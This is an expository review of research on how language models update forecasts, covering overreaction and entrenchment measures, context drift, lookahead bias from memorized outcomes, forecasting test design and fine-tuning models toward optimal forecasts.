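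Both measures detect overreaction in a simple example. Suppose two answers are equally likely, and a forecaster receives two independent signals that are each right 60% of the time but treats them as right 80% of the time. After the first signal, the forecaster assigns 80% probability to the answer it favours. The second signal agrees with the first 52% of the time, which raises this belief to 94%, and otherwise returns it to 50%. On average, a belief of 80% therefore falls to 73%, and a belief of 20% rises to 27%, which gives a Martingale score of −0.24. In this second step, movement averages 0.107 but uncertainty falls by only 0.022, so Z is 0.085.

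The opposite mistake, treating signals that are right 80% of the time as right only 60% of the time, gives a Martingale score of +0.31. A positive score can therefore mean either that a model reinforced its view without good reason or that it had responded too little to the evidence it already had.

### Reasoning without new data

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question. The models forecast events from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, judged opinions from a forum where people invite counterarguments, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. GPT-4o rated the belief expressed in each step from 0 to 1.

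With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt had positive scores. The table shows the average score for each subject across the six models and three prompts.

| Subject | Step-by-step reasoning | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Event forecasts | +0.037 | −0.010 |
| Contested opinions | +0.102 | +0.072 |
| Acceptance of papers | +0.057 | +0.143 |

He et al. report a higher average, 0.086, for step-by-step reasoning about papers, apparently because they counted three negative scores as positive. All three came from a prompt that told the model to keep its first view, which should have made the scores more positive.

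Entrenchment was weakest in event forecasting. None of the 18 debate scores for forecasts differed significantly from zero, but 15 of the 18 scores for step-by-step reasoning did. Each score covers a single step, so the effect could build up over several steps. If a score of 0.037 applied to each of ten steps, a 60-point gap between two forecasts would grow to 86 points with no new information.

A prompt that encouraged critical thinking lowered the average forecasting score from 0.031 to 0.018, but nearly all of this improvement came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose score fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The other five models averaged 0.022 without the prompt and 0.021 with it.

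A model may begin with a cautious answer, recall relevant facts and become more confident for good reason, which would also produce a positive Martingale score. The accuracy data count against this explanation for event forecasts. Combinations of model and prompt with Martingale scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores, and at a Martingale score of about 0.04 the forecasts were worse than always answering 50%. He and colleagues describe the link as causal, but they compared different models and prompts, so something else about a combination may have caused both its entrenchment and its errors.

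The study covers only what happens as a model reasons. It leaves the search for outside evidence to future work, so its scores don't show how the same models would respond to news.

### Results that arrive in rounds

Akke and colleagues studied that situation in experiments on chemical reactions, proteins and materials. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 each chose three to ten experiments per round for ten rounds. The seven datasets offered between 301 and about 159,000 possible experiments. The researchers repeated every condition 15 times.

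The three versions of the prompt, ranging from real names to arbitrary words, gave the model progressively less prior information but presented new data in the same way. If rich background knowledge causes entrenchment, the model should have become entrenched with the real names but not with the arbitrary words.

Akke and colleagues estimated the models' beliefs in two ways. First, they had GPT-5-mini read each model's reasoning and, for every component of an experiment, such as the solvent or the temperature, give each option a probability of belonging to the best combination. Second, they ignored the reasoning and counted how often each option appeared in the experiments the model chose, adjusting towards equal probabilities because the batches were small. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.76 across 13,484 reasoning records. The researchers left one dataset out of this analysis because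 its mixtures of metals made beliefs about single components hard to define.

Both estimates indicated overreaction. Excess movement was positive and the Martingale score was negative in every round and with all three prompts, even after correcting for noise in the estimated beliefs. More background knowledge did not entrench beliefs.

Each estimate may exaggerate changes in belief. GPT-5-mini's probabilities were overconfident compared with the true results, and Akke and colleagues could not tell whether the overconfidence came from GPT-5-mini or from the models it was reading. Choices can also exaggerate changes, since a chemist who gives one solvent a 40% chance of being best may still use it in all five of the next experiments, then drop it completely after a bad result. The agreement between the estimates is reassuring, but they could still share an error.

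Akke and colleagues conclude that the first batch overwrote most of the prior, because it moved beliefs about three times as far as a typical later batch. But a large first move can be rational, since a Bayesian also learns most at the start. In the Beta model used earlier for base rates, a prior worth four batches of data would also make the first movement about three times the average of the next eight. The evidence of overreaction is that beliefs moved further than the fall in uncertainty justified.

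The averages also hide one dataset in which prior knowledge persisted. Its best ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst) was the obscure CgMe-PPh. When GPT-5.4 saw the real names, it used CgMe-PPh in 5.6% of its experiments and the popular X-Phos in 63.3%. When arbitrary words replaced the names, it used CgMe-PPh in 48.5% and X-Phos in 12.3%. In a fifth of the runs with real names, GPT-5.4 never mentioned CgMe-PPh.

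The model rarely tested the obscure ligand, so it rarely saw results that could have changed its view. In another dataset, a similar prior faded once the models saw results. Naming the protein made them choose the amino acid tryptophan more often in the first round (6.5% of selections instead of 4.8%), but over all ten rounds the difference was no longer significant. An agent that chooses its own evidence can therefore overreact to what it sees and still keep a belief it rarely tests.

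Reasoning also strengthened the models' tendency to choose experiments close to those already in the context. An event forecaster could make a similar mistake by repeatedly searching for news about the development that first changed its forecast.

### Which conditions favour each error

In the study by He and colleagues, models had rich background knowledge but received no new data, and they became entrenched in their beliefs. In the study by Akke and colleagues, models received new data and overreacted to it, whether they had rich background knowledge or none. Receiving new evidence therefore seems to matter more than how much the model already knows. The comparison is imperfect because the studies used different models and covered different kinds of belief.

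Models don't always overreact to new data. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* describes repeated games in which a model had to infer its opponent's type from the opponent's moves. Suppose one type plays A 70% of the time and the other plays it 30% of the time. Each A should multiply the odds of the first type by 2.33. The researchers estimated the model's belief from its internal activations and compared each change in the log odds with the change Bayes' rule requires.

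Llama 3.1 70B's early updates were about the right size, but later ones were too small. On this scale, an update half the correct size means that each A multiplies the odds by only 1.53. By round 10, the correlation between the models' updates and the Bayesian ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. The games fit in a short context, so the amount of text is probably not the cause. The method may explain part of the decline, because further changes are hard to detect once a belief is close to certainty.

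After 15 rounds, the researchers could recover the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's internal activations more easily than the middle ones, so recent moves had not simply replaced earlier ones. This is evidence about which moves the activations preserve, not how much weight each one gets in a forecast.

The conditions in the three studies tentatively suggest that a model is more likely to become entrenched when it keeps reasoning about the same material, and to overreact when it receives a few noisy results about a large unknown space. After many similar observations, it may respond too little to the next one. All of these conditions can occur within a single news forecasting question.

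### How small deviations add up

A simple calculation shows why it matters how much of an error carries over between turns. It is an illustration and does not describe any particular model. Let d(t) be the distance between a forecast and the correct value at turn t. Each turn keeps a share w of the previous deviation and adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1:

d(t) = w × d(t − 1) + noise

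This is the AR(1) process again, with w as the persistence. Once the variance of d settles at a value v, it satisfies v = w² × v + 1, so the long-run standard deviation, or spread, is 1/√(1 − w²). The table assumes that the forecast starts at the correct value.

| Share kept (w) | Turns for a deviation to halve | Spread after 10 turns | Spread after 100 turns | Long-run spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
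| 0.5 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 2.15 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 0.98 | 34 | 2.90 | 4.98 | 5.03 |
| 1 | never | 3.16 | 10 | no limit |

The same small error per turn can therefore be harmless or serious, depending on how quickly the forecast returns to the fundamental. A short test can't easily distinguish the last two rows, because their spreads after 10 turns are 2.90 and 3.16, although only the first will eventually stop growing.

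Resetting the forecast to the correct value every ten turns keeps the spread at or below 3.16, even when w is 1. Halving the deviation every ten turns works almost as well, and the spread eventually peaks at 3.65. These corrections are less effective against errors that are always in the same direction. If each turn also adds 0.2 to the deviation, the average deviation approaches 0.2/(1 − w), which is 0.4 when w is 0.5 and 10 when w is 0.98.

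### Views that change as the context grows

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured such changes by asking a model for its position before and after a long task. In the debate and persuasion tasks, the model discussed moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model for up to ten rounds. In the reading and research tasks, it read up to 80,000 words of political writing or did its own web research, and answered 51 survey questions on policies such as gun control. The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed for the four models that did all the tasks.

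| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

Some answers would change if the researchers asked the same question twice, because the models' output is partly random. This effect was probably small for GPT-5, since only 1.7% of its positions changed after research. The debates used different questions, though, so 1.7% is only a rough guide to random changes there.

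In the persuasion task, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed their stated positions mostly in the early rounds. Their actions, which the researchers measured by giving them tools whose use implied a position, kept changing as the conversation went on. When models read books, longer extracts from conservative ones generally changed more positions, while progressive ones usually had their effect early or not at all.

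To test whether the relevant arguments caused these changes, Geng and colleagues removed up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey question. In many cases, positions still changed about as often as before. The researchers suggest that the general framing of the material was responsible. However, an 80,000-word text has roughly 4,000 sentences, so about 95% of it remained, and the removed sentences may not have contained all the relevant arguments.

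Unlike a forecast, a position on gun control also has no correct probability to compare it with, and a good argument can be a reason to change it. These experiments show that the context can shift a model's position considerably, but not that the model gave the new material too much weight.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) examined whether deviations keep growing over a conversation in *Drift No More?*. They asked small and medium-sized models to rewrite a passage repeatedly under fixed rules, including a formal tone and exactly three bullet points, while later instructions conflicted with those rules. At each of eight turns, they measured how far each model's next-word probabilities diverged from GPT-4.1's. The divergence rose and fell without a lasting upward trend.

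Dongre and colleagues regressed each change in divergence on the current level of divergence. Adding 1 to the slope gives w from the illustration, so w was −0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B. They interpret the negative slopes as a force that pulls the models back. But a series of independent random values also gives a slope of about −1, so the 70B result may only mean that almost nothing carried over from one turn to the next. That result is evidence against rapid accumulation of divergence in this writing task, but eight turns are too few to detect slow drift.

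### A model's own answers in its context

News and other new data give a model a reason to change its forecast. The model's own earlier output appears in the same context but usually contains no outside information. Two experiments separate the effect of the earlier output from that of new evidence.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. Some versions of the second prompt showed Gemma its first answer, and others replaced that answer with "xx".

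Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible. Gemma never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. The same model had produced the first answer from the same question, so showing that answer provided no new evidence about the city.

Although the model can be too attached to its own answer, it also gave opposing advice more weight than Bayes' rule allows. If a model is 75% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 56%, so it should keep the answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that opposing advice reduced confidence too much, and that supporting advice did not have a matching effect.

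In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied how models react to their own mistakes over many turns. They gave models a list pairing words with numbers. At each turn, the model had to look up the number for a word and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. Without reasoning, though, even Qwen3-32B had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

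The researchers then replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones. When all the past answers were correct, any loss of accuracy by turn 100 had to come from the length of the context, and very large models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect. When some of the past answers were wrong, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for larger models, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. A model trained to produce likely continuations of text may respond to a history full of mistakes by making more of them.

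Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. This independence would protect a forecaster from old mistakes, but the forecaster would lose information if its earlier forecast were the only record of evidence no longer in the context.

Unrelated text can also interfere with a value that a model carries forward. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models updated a written counter at every step. Inserting blocks of text into the context hurt their tracking of the counter far more than it hurt their work on the current step. An agent could likewise read today's news correctly but lose track of the estimate it is supposed to update.

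Applying these results to long-running forecasts requires inference. Akke and colleagues observed ten rounds of experiments, Geng and colleagues measured opinions, and Sinha and colleagues used sums with exact answers. The simulated markets ran for 50 periods, and models in them switched from following the fundamental to following the trend, but the other participants' forecasts made that switch profitable. No one seems to have published an experiment in which a model forecasts one outside quantity over hundreds of turns and the correct forecast is known at each turn. The errors found so far could accumulate in such a setting, but their size and even their direction are uncertain.

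### Reminders, shorter histories and tools

The simplest remedy for drift is to restate the fundamental at intervals. Dongre and colleagues came closest to testing this when they restated the user's goal at turns 4 and 7 of simulated customer-service conversations. The reminders reduced three models' average divergence from GPT-4.1 by 6% to 12%. Another model's ratings of how well the responses fitted the goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated long-run divergence for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for the 70B model from 14.8 to 15.7.

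These reminders repeated an instruction, which a model should follow. If a reminder restates a base rate instead, the model must still weigh it against the evidence. Repetition could also cause a new error if the model treats five reminders of one base rate as five separate sources.

Removing earlier turns more directly addresses a model's tendency to stick with its own output. Sinha and colleagues found that it reduced the effect of past mistakes in models without reasoning. Asking these models to check their answers helped less and did not fully solve the problem.

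When Akke and colleagues hid the list of past results from agents that had a statistical tool, they also switched off a filter that let the agents exclude options from the tool's suggestions. They therefore tested the two changes separately with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Hiding the list made the choices more varied with or without the filter, while switching off only the filter had little effect.

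Hiding the list also had a drawback. When the agents kept the filter, they repeatedly used it to impose the same prior beliefs, because they couldn't see which options they had already excluded. With real chemical names, this version scored slightly worse than the standard agent. Clearing the context can therefore strengthen a prior by removing the record of how the model has applied it. Akke and colleagues measured how hiding the list affected choices but didn't measure its effect on the Martingale score, so it is unclear whether hiding the list also reduced overreaction in beliefs.

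The statistical tool gave the agents an explicit estimate of uncertainty. When the list remained visible, the tool closed about half of the gap between the agents' choices and those of statistical methods that seek out uncertain options, but it did not reliably improve the agents' results.

A forecasting agent could keep a short written record of the evidence and its current probability estimate. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* gives some indirect support for this, since its explicit counter stayed accurate when nothing interfered with it. In another study, which followed 196 dependent tool calls, models lost track of a round number that they had not written down.

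*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tests a version of this design on forecasting questions. The agent carries a summary of the evidence and a probability from one search to the next, and a language model updates both. The study compares this method with explicit Bayesian updating, in which a language model rates how typical the new evidence would be on a scale from 0 to 10, once assuming the event will happen and once assuming it won't. A formula then turns the two ratings into a new probability.

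Multiplying the evidence from every search would count overlapping reports more than once, so the rating prompt includes a summary of the earlier evidence. It leaves out the current probability, which could influence the ratings. Removing the summary raised the Brier score by 0.0057 (95% interval −0.0122 to 0.0290), so the test was too small to show whether the summary made the forecasts better or worse.

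## What the measures can and cannot show

Much of the evidence on how models weigh trends and fundamentals comes from two regression slopes, the error-revision coefficient and the Martingale score. Random error in forecasts or in measured beliefs pushes both slopes towards apparent overreaction. A further problem in studies of real returns and events is that the model may have read about the outcome during training.

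### When the worse forecaster gets the milder score

The error-revision coefficient, b, is least reliable where the latest value is least informative. The calculation below is not from the studies that use b. Take a series with a mean of 0 and no persistence, so the best forecast is always 0, and a forecaster who perceives a persistence of p. This forecaster first predicts p² × x(t − 1) for the value at t + 1, and one period later changes the forecast to p × x(t). So

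error = x(t + 1) − p × x(t)

revision = p × x(t) − p² × x(t − 1)

The three values of x are independent and have the same variance, V. Only x(t) appears in both lines, so the covariance of error and revision is −p² × V. The variance of the revision is (p² + p⁴) × V, and dividing the first by the second gives

b = −1/(1 + p²)

The table applies this to a series whose noise has a standard deviation of 20.

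| Perceived persistence (true value 0) | b | Standard deviation of one-period forecasts | Increase in average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.99 | 2 | 1% |
| 0.5 | −0.80 | 10 | 25% |
| 0.9 | −0.55 | 18 | 81% |

The forecaster in the first row is almost perfect but gets the worst score, because b measures what share of a typical revision was a mistake, regardless of its size. At 0.1 the revisions are tiny, but nearly all of each one is unjustified. At 0.9 part of each revision corrects the large mistake in the previous forecast, so the revisions look better on average.

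As true persistence rises, b gets better at separating small errors in perceived persistence from large ones. If the true persistence is 0.2, perceiving 0.4 gives a b of −0.46 and perceiving 0.9 gives −0.44, so b hardly separates a small error from a very large one. If the true persistence is 0.6, the larger error gives the more negative b, with −0.13 for a perceived 0.7 and −0.21 for a perceived 0.9.

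Even a correct b is hard to estimate when forecasts barely move. In *Overreaction and Working Memory* (2020), Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues simulated forecasters who take the rational forecast and exaggerate the latest surprise. When persistence was below about 0.5, the confidence intervals for b became very wide. In their similar simulation with 45 forecasters making 40 forecasts each, estimates of perceived persistence stayed almost exactly on the theoretical value throughout.

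### Random error that looks like overreaction

Afrouzi and colleagues also warn that noise in a forecast can make b negative mechanically, because the same forecast enters the error with a minus sign and the revision with a plus sign. A second calculation shows how much this could matter for language models. Suppose a forecaster knows the true persistence and makes the best forecast every time, but adds an independent random error with variance N to each one. If S is the variance of the noise in the series, then

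b = −N/(rho² × S + 2N)

The table compares this formula, for random errors with a standard deviation of 15, with the coefficients that Gao and colleagues measured for Qwen3-32B.

| True persistence | Qwen3-32B's b | b for the best forecast plus random error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.48 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.44 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.38 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.32 |
| 1 | −0.260 | −0.26 |

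A forecaster who never extrapolates would therefore produce nearly the same column, including the stronger "overreaction" at low persistence. The spread of the forecasts also doesn't show whether a model is extrapolating. At a persistence of 0, Qwen3-32B's spread of 18.9 is close to what copying the latest value would give, but random errors of that size around the correct answer would produce the same spread. Perceived persistence would distinguish the two, since it would be near 1 for a model that copies the latest value and near 0 for one that makes random errors, but Gao and colleagues do not report it. The finding for people is better supported because Afrouzi and colleagues measured perceived persistence directly.

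Errors of this kind are common in human forecasts. Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying Noise in Survey Expectations*, estimate that noise accounts for 10% to 30% of professional forecasters' mean squared error, about as much as bias does. *Noise in Expectations* (2024) finds that the noise in stock analysts' forecasts grows with the horizon, which can reverse the sign of b at long horizons whether or not analysts overreact. The formula above suggests why. If the earlier forecast is noisier than the later one, revisions get larger but their covariance with the final error stays the same. This moves b towards 0, so a model's score could improve because its two-period forecasts got worse.

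Researchers who report b should therefore also report perceived persistence and the spread of forecasts. Low perceived persistence with a large spread indicates erratic forecasts, while high perceived persistence indicates that the model follows the latest value. But Afrouzi and colleagues point out that perceived persistence is meaningful only when the series is an AR(1) process and forecasters see nothing but its past values. Neither condition holds for inflation or company sales, so economists use b there. With a language model, unlike a survey respondent, a researcher can ask the same question in twenty wordings and measure the noise directly.

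### Noise in measured beliefs

The Martingale score has a similar flaw. Suppose a model's belief stays at 50%, but the program that reads its reasoning records 60% in one round and 50% in the next. The belief then appears to have started high and fallen. If the program had recorded 40% first, the belief would appear to have started low and risen. Both errors produce a negative slope, which researchers interpret as overreaction, even though the belief never changed.

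Akke and colleagues work out the size of this effect. For a rational updater, the expected slope is

−(noise variance)/(belief variance + noise variance)

If the noise variance is a quarter of the variance of the true beliefs, the slope is −0.25/1.25, or −0.2. The excess movement of beliefs, Z, is also too high, because each recorded change contains the noise from two readings.

Their correction uses the belief from the round before. They replace the usual slope with

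covariance of the next change with the previous belief / covariance of the current belief with the previous belief

The noise in the previous reading does not affect the next change, so it drops out of the numerator, and a rational updater's slope returns to 0. For Z, the noise is estimated from successive changes. A reading that is too high makes one change too large and the next too small, and the strength of this pattern determines how much to subtract. Real overreaction also makes successive changes reverse, so this method tends to subtract too much, which is a cautious error for a study that reports overreaction.

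Akke and colleagues tested both corrections on a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly, adding about as much noise as they had found in the language models' beliefs. The Martingale score was −0.035 before the correction, with a 95% interval that excluded 0, and +0.002 after it. They credit Claude Opus 4.8 with noticing the bias while it was looking for bugs, although the fix it proposed was incomplete.

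The correction assumes that the reading errors in different rounds are independent. If the program that reads the reasoning misjudges a model's style, some of its error will carry over to the next round. If half of each error carries over, and the noise variance is again a quarter of the belief variance, a rational updater would still have a corrected slope of about −0.06.

He and colleagues did not correct for noise, so this bias also affects the positive scores they found when models reasoned without new data. Noise pushes the slope down, so those models may have been more entrenched than the scores suggest. If the noise variance was only 5% of the belief variance, the average score of +0.037 for event forecasts would correspond to a true slope of about +0.09. The true slope for debates could likewise be slightly positive, even though the average score was slightly negative.

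### Outcomes the model has already read

*Lookahead bias* arises when a model's training data already contain what it is asked to forecast. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for past economic figures, giving it only the series name and the date. Its figures for the US unemployment rate were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for months before its training data ended in October 2023, and by 0.26 points for later months.

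Telling the model to ignore what it knows has little effect. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in a given quarter was above 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later ones. For quarters after its training data ended, of which there were only about five, it was right 40% of the time. An instruction changes the context but not the weights, so the remembered figure still influences the answer.

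A wrong forecast doesn't prove that the model had forgotten the outcome, because the model may be playing someone who doesn't know it. The models that played economists in 2021 had been trained on text about that year's inflation, yet their inflation forecasts were far too low. Those forecasts may imitate how such an economist would reason rather than show how the models themselves weigh evidence.

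Researchers often remove names and dates so that the model can't recall the answer. This works poorly for long texts. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the opening remarks from companies' earnings calls, with the names, numbers, places and dates removed. It identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and it gave the right quarter and year for 93% of Apple's. A bare list of twelve returns contains far fewer clues. Even so, a model's failure to name the company doesn't prove that its memory had no influence on the forecast.

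Masking a company's name also hides its industry, size and usual growth, which are the fundamentals a forecaster should use. That leaves the model with mostly the recent trend, so a masked experiment may exaggerate how much weight the model would give the trend in ordinary use.

### Leaks through search and through the choice of questions

Web searches can also leak later information to a model, even when they are limited to earlier dates. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a search limited to January–September 2024 that returned a page, supposedly from January, mentioning a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. Such leaks can happen because websites update old pages without changing the date, or show current headlines in sidebars. The ranking of results can also reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period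 before December 2018 prominently displayed the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

The choice of questions can also reveal answers when a test includes only questions that have already been settled. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If it appears in a 2025 test, the answer must be "no", because a "yes" could not have come before 2026. Conversely, a question on whether a country will have a civil war before 2036 can settle early only as "yes". They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had settled early.

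If a researcher keeps only the questions that settled early, the event happened in all of them, even if its true ten-year base rate is 10%. A forecaster who sensibly stayed near 10% would then appear to have ignored the news. Questions that researchers write from old news articles have a milder form of the same bias, because journalists mostly report things that happened.

The safest test uses events that happened after the model's release. The official end date of the training data is a less reliable cutoff because developers may add later material during alignment or in the instructions they place before each conversation.

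### Tests that detect memory

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure a model's memory by giving it only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asking whether the share price went up or down that day. The model can also answer "unknown". Its *lookahead propensity* is the combined probability it assigns to "up" and "down". Llama-3.3-70B assigned "up" a probability of 0.9999 for the day in July 2020 when Kodak's shares rose by about 318%. The average propensity was well above zero for years covered by the training data and fell almost to zero in the year after the data ended.

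Gao and colleagues test whether this memory affects forecasts by regressing the outcome on the model's forecast, the lookahead propensity and the product of the two. A positive coefficient on the product means that forecasts are more accurate where the model remembers more. When the propensity rose by one standard deviation, the link between forecast and outcome strengthened by about 32% in their test on news headlines and next-day returns, and by about 12% in their test on companies' investment spending.

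Models tend to remember days with dramatic news, and such news may be easier to interpret even without remembering the outcome. Gao and colleagues answer this by showing that the effect disappears after the training data end. But the propensity is then close to zero for every company, which leaves little variation to estimate an effect from. Their more direct evidence is that the direction the model remembered, when prompted without any news, predicted returns within the training period.

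*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) shows that such tests need a better baseline than chance. They asked models whether US growth in a given quarter was above 2%, and scored each model by how often it rated a strong quarter above a weak one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Some models whose training text ended before most of the quarters in the test scored as high as 0.64, because general impressions of a period can line up with its growth. Six of seven modern models still did significantly better than a series of small models trained only on text from before each quarter's year.

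A model may remember later events without that memory improving a forecast. When Arunkumar and colleagues added the models' readings of central bank documents to a statistical forecast of growth, knowledge of the future changed the error by a few percent at most. Their test could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 9% to 13%, so the effect on the forecasts remains unknown.

### Which way leakage distorts the findings

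Leakage usually hides overextrapolation, because remembered outcomes pull the measured persistence towards the true value. Suppose a forecast gives weight w to the remembered outcome and the rest to what the model would have predicted without remembering it. Regressing the forecast on the latest value then gives a perceived persistence of (1 − w) × p + w × rho, where p is the perceived persistence without leakage and rho is the true persistence. If p is 0.7, rho is 0.4 and w is one third, the measured figure is 0.6.

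The effect on b depends on when the leak occurs. If the outcome influences both forecasts of the same value equally, errors and revisions shrink in the same proportion and b does not change. If it leaks only into the later forecast, such as through a search result, the revision moves towards the outcome and b rises, which hides overreaction or creates apparent underreaction. Gao and colleagues similarly argue, about their own stock forecasts, that a model with knowledge of future returns would make profitable forecasts instead of extrapolating from past returns.

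With two exceptions, lookahead bias is a bigger threat to favourable results, such as accurate forecasts of past events or large gains from news, than to findings of overextrapolation. The first exception is that a model may remember what commentators expected at the time instead of what happened, and commentators extrapolate. The second is that if researchers choose famous episodes in which a trend continued, a model that remembers them will seem to follow trends.

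### A test that isolates the weighting

When a series is newly generated and the prompt states the rule behind it, a model can't recall the outcomes and doesn't have to estimate anything. Afrouzi and colleagues came close to the right design in their work with human forecasters. They combined six levels of persistence with two versions of the instructions, one of which gave the long-run mean. They never disclosed the persistence, because they wanted to see how people work out a forecasting rule. To isolate how a model weighs recent trends against fundamentals, a researcher should disclose the persistence in half of the cases.

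Suppose the prompt lists 40 values ending in 104, 117, 130 and 150, and states that the series has a long-run mean of 100 and that, on average, 40% of any deviation remains in the next period. The latest deviation is 50, so the correct forecast is 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 120. A model that answers 135 has given the latest value a weight of 0.7. The table shows how the correct forecast changes with the stated rule when the final four values stay the same.

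| Stated rule | Correct next value | Correct change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 100, persistence 0 | 100 | −50 |
| Mean of 100, persistence 0.4 | 120 | −30 |
| Random walk | 150 | 0 |
| Each change is half the previous one, on average | 160 | +10 |

The earlier 36 values should come from the stated rule, so that the history doesn't contradict the prompt. In the last two rows, the forecast should take the trend into account, so a model that always predicts a return to 100 fails there. Without such rows, a model could get a perfect score by always predicting a return to the mean. The researcher should also use runs that end below the mean or close to it, in case the model treats rises and falls differently.

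Half of the prompts should ask for the next value and half for the change. A mean of 100 prevents a model that simply tends to answer with small numbers from looking rational by answering 0. Showing some series as charts and others as lists would test whether the last number in a list has extra influence on the forecast.

The researcher should ask the model, in conversations separate from the forecast, to repeat the stated mean and persistence and to calculate 100 + 0.4 × 50. In the same conversation, a model that has just written "120" may copy it into its forecast. If the model can do both tasks and still forecasts 135, the error is in how it weighs the latest value against the mean.

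When the prompt withholds the rule, the fair standard becomes the best estimate a statistician could make from the same 40 values, instead of 120. The difference between the two versions shows how much of the model's error comes from not knowing the fundamental.

To distinguish a perceived persistence of 0.5 from a true 0.4 with 80% power at the 5% level, such a test needs about 370 series for each combination of conditions if the random errors in a model's forecasts have a standard deviation of 15. If the standard deviation is 5, about 40 are enough.

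The same design works for events if the prompt gives the counts behind the base rate. For example, a 10% base rate could come from 2 cases in 20 or from 20 in 200. If the same new trials change a model's forecast by the same amount either way, the model does not account for the sample size behind the base rate.

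## Training models to give fundamentals their due weight

Researchers can also train a model on the simulated series they use to test how it weighs a trend against a mean, because they know the best forecast for each series. Prompts only partly reduced overextrapolation, and Gao and colleagues argue that the tendency is stored in the model's weights, which a prompt can't change. Researchers have tried to change the weights by training models on the best forecasts, on the choices of a program that follows Bayes' rule, and with rewards for forecasts of real events.

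### Fine-tuning on the best forecast

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Changing all 32 billion weights of Qwen3-32B would take hundreds of gigabytes of memory and could damage abilities unrelated to forecasting. Gao and colleagues therefore used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them.

Inside the model, each token is a list of numbers, x, which a layer multiplies by a table of weights, W. LoRA changes the output from Wx to

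Wx + BAx

Here A is a table with few rows and B is one with few columns. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million weights. With 16 rows in A and 16 columns in B, the correction uses 160,000 numbers, or 0.6% as many. B starts at zero, so the correction has no effect at first, and training adjusts only A and B.

The researchers simulated 128 series for each of the six persistence levels, which gave about 30,000 training examples. Each example paired past values with the best forecast, calculated from the true persistence. With a persistence of 0.4 and a latest value of 50, the model learned to forecast 20 and then 8, regardless of which values the simulation produced next. The training run cost a few hundred dollars.

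After training, the error-revision coefficient b on new series ranged from −0.073 to −0.003, and none of the six values was statistically distinguishable from zero. Before training, b ranged from −0.456 to −0.260.

### Better forecasts and a flattering measure

Random error can distort b, so as a check, the table compares the standard deviations of the forecasts before and after training with those of the best forecasts. It leaves out the random walk, which has no fixed spread.

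| True persistence | One period ahead: best | Before | After | Two periods ahead: best | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 | 0 | 21.2 | 12.1 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 | 0.8 | 21.7 | 11.8 |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 12.2 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 | 9.0 | 25.6 | 16.0 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 21.3 | 35.2 | 26.5 |

The one-period forecasts improved greatly. When persistence is 0, any forecast other than 0 is an avoidable error. The average avoidable squared error fell from 357 to 16, not counting the 400 that comes from noise. A regression that estimates the mean and persistence from 40 values would have an avoidable squared error of about 20, so there was little room for further improvement.

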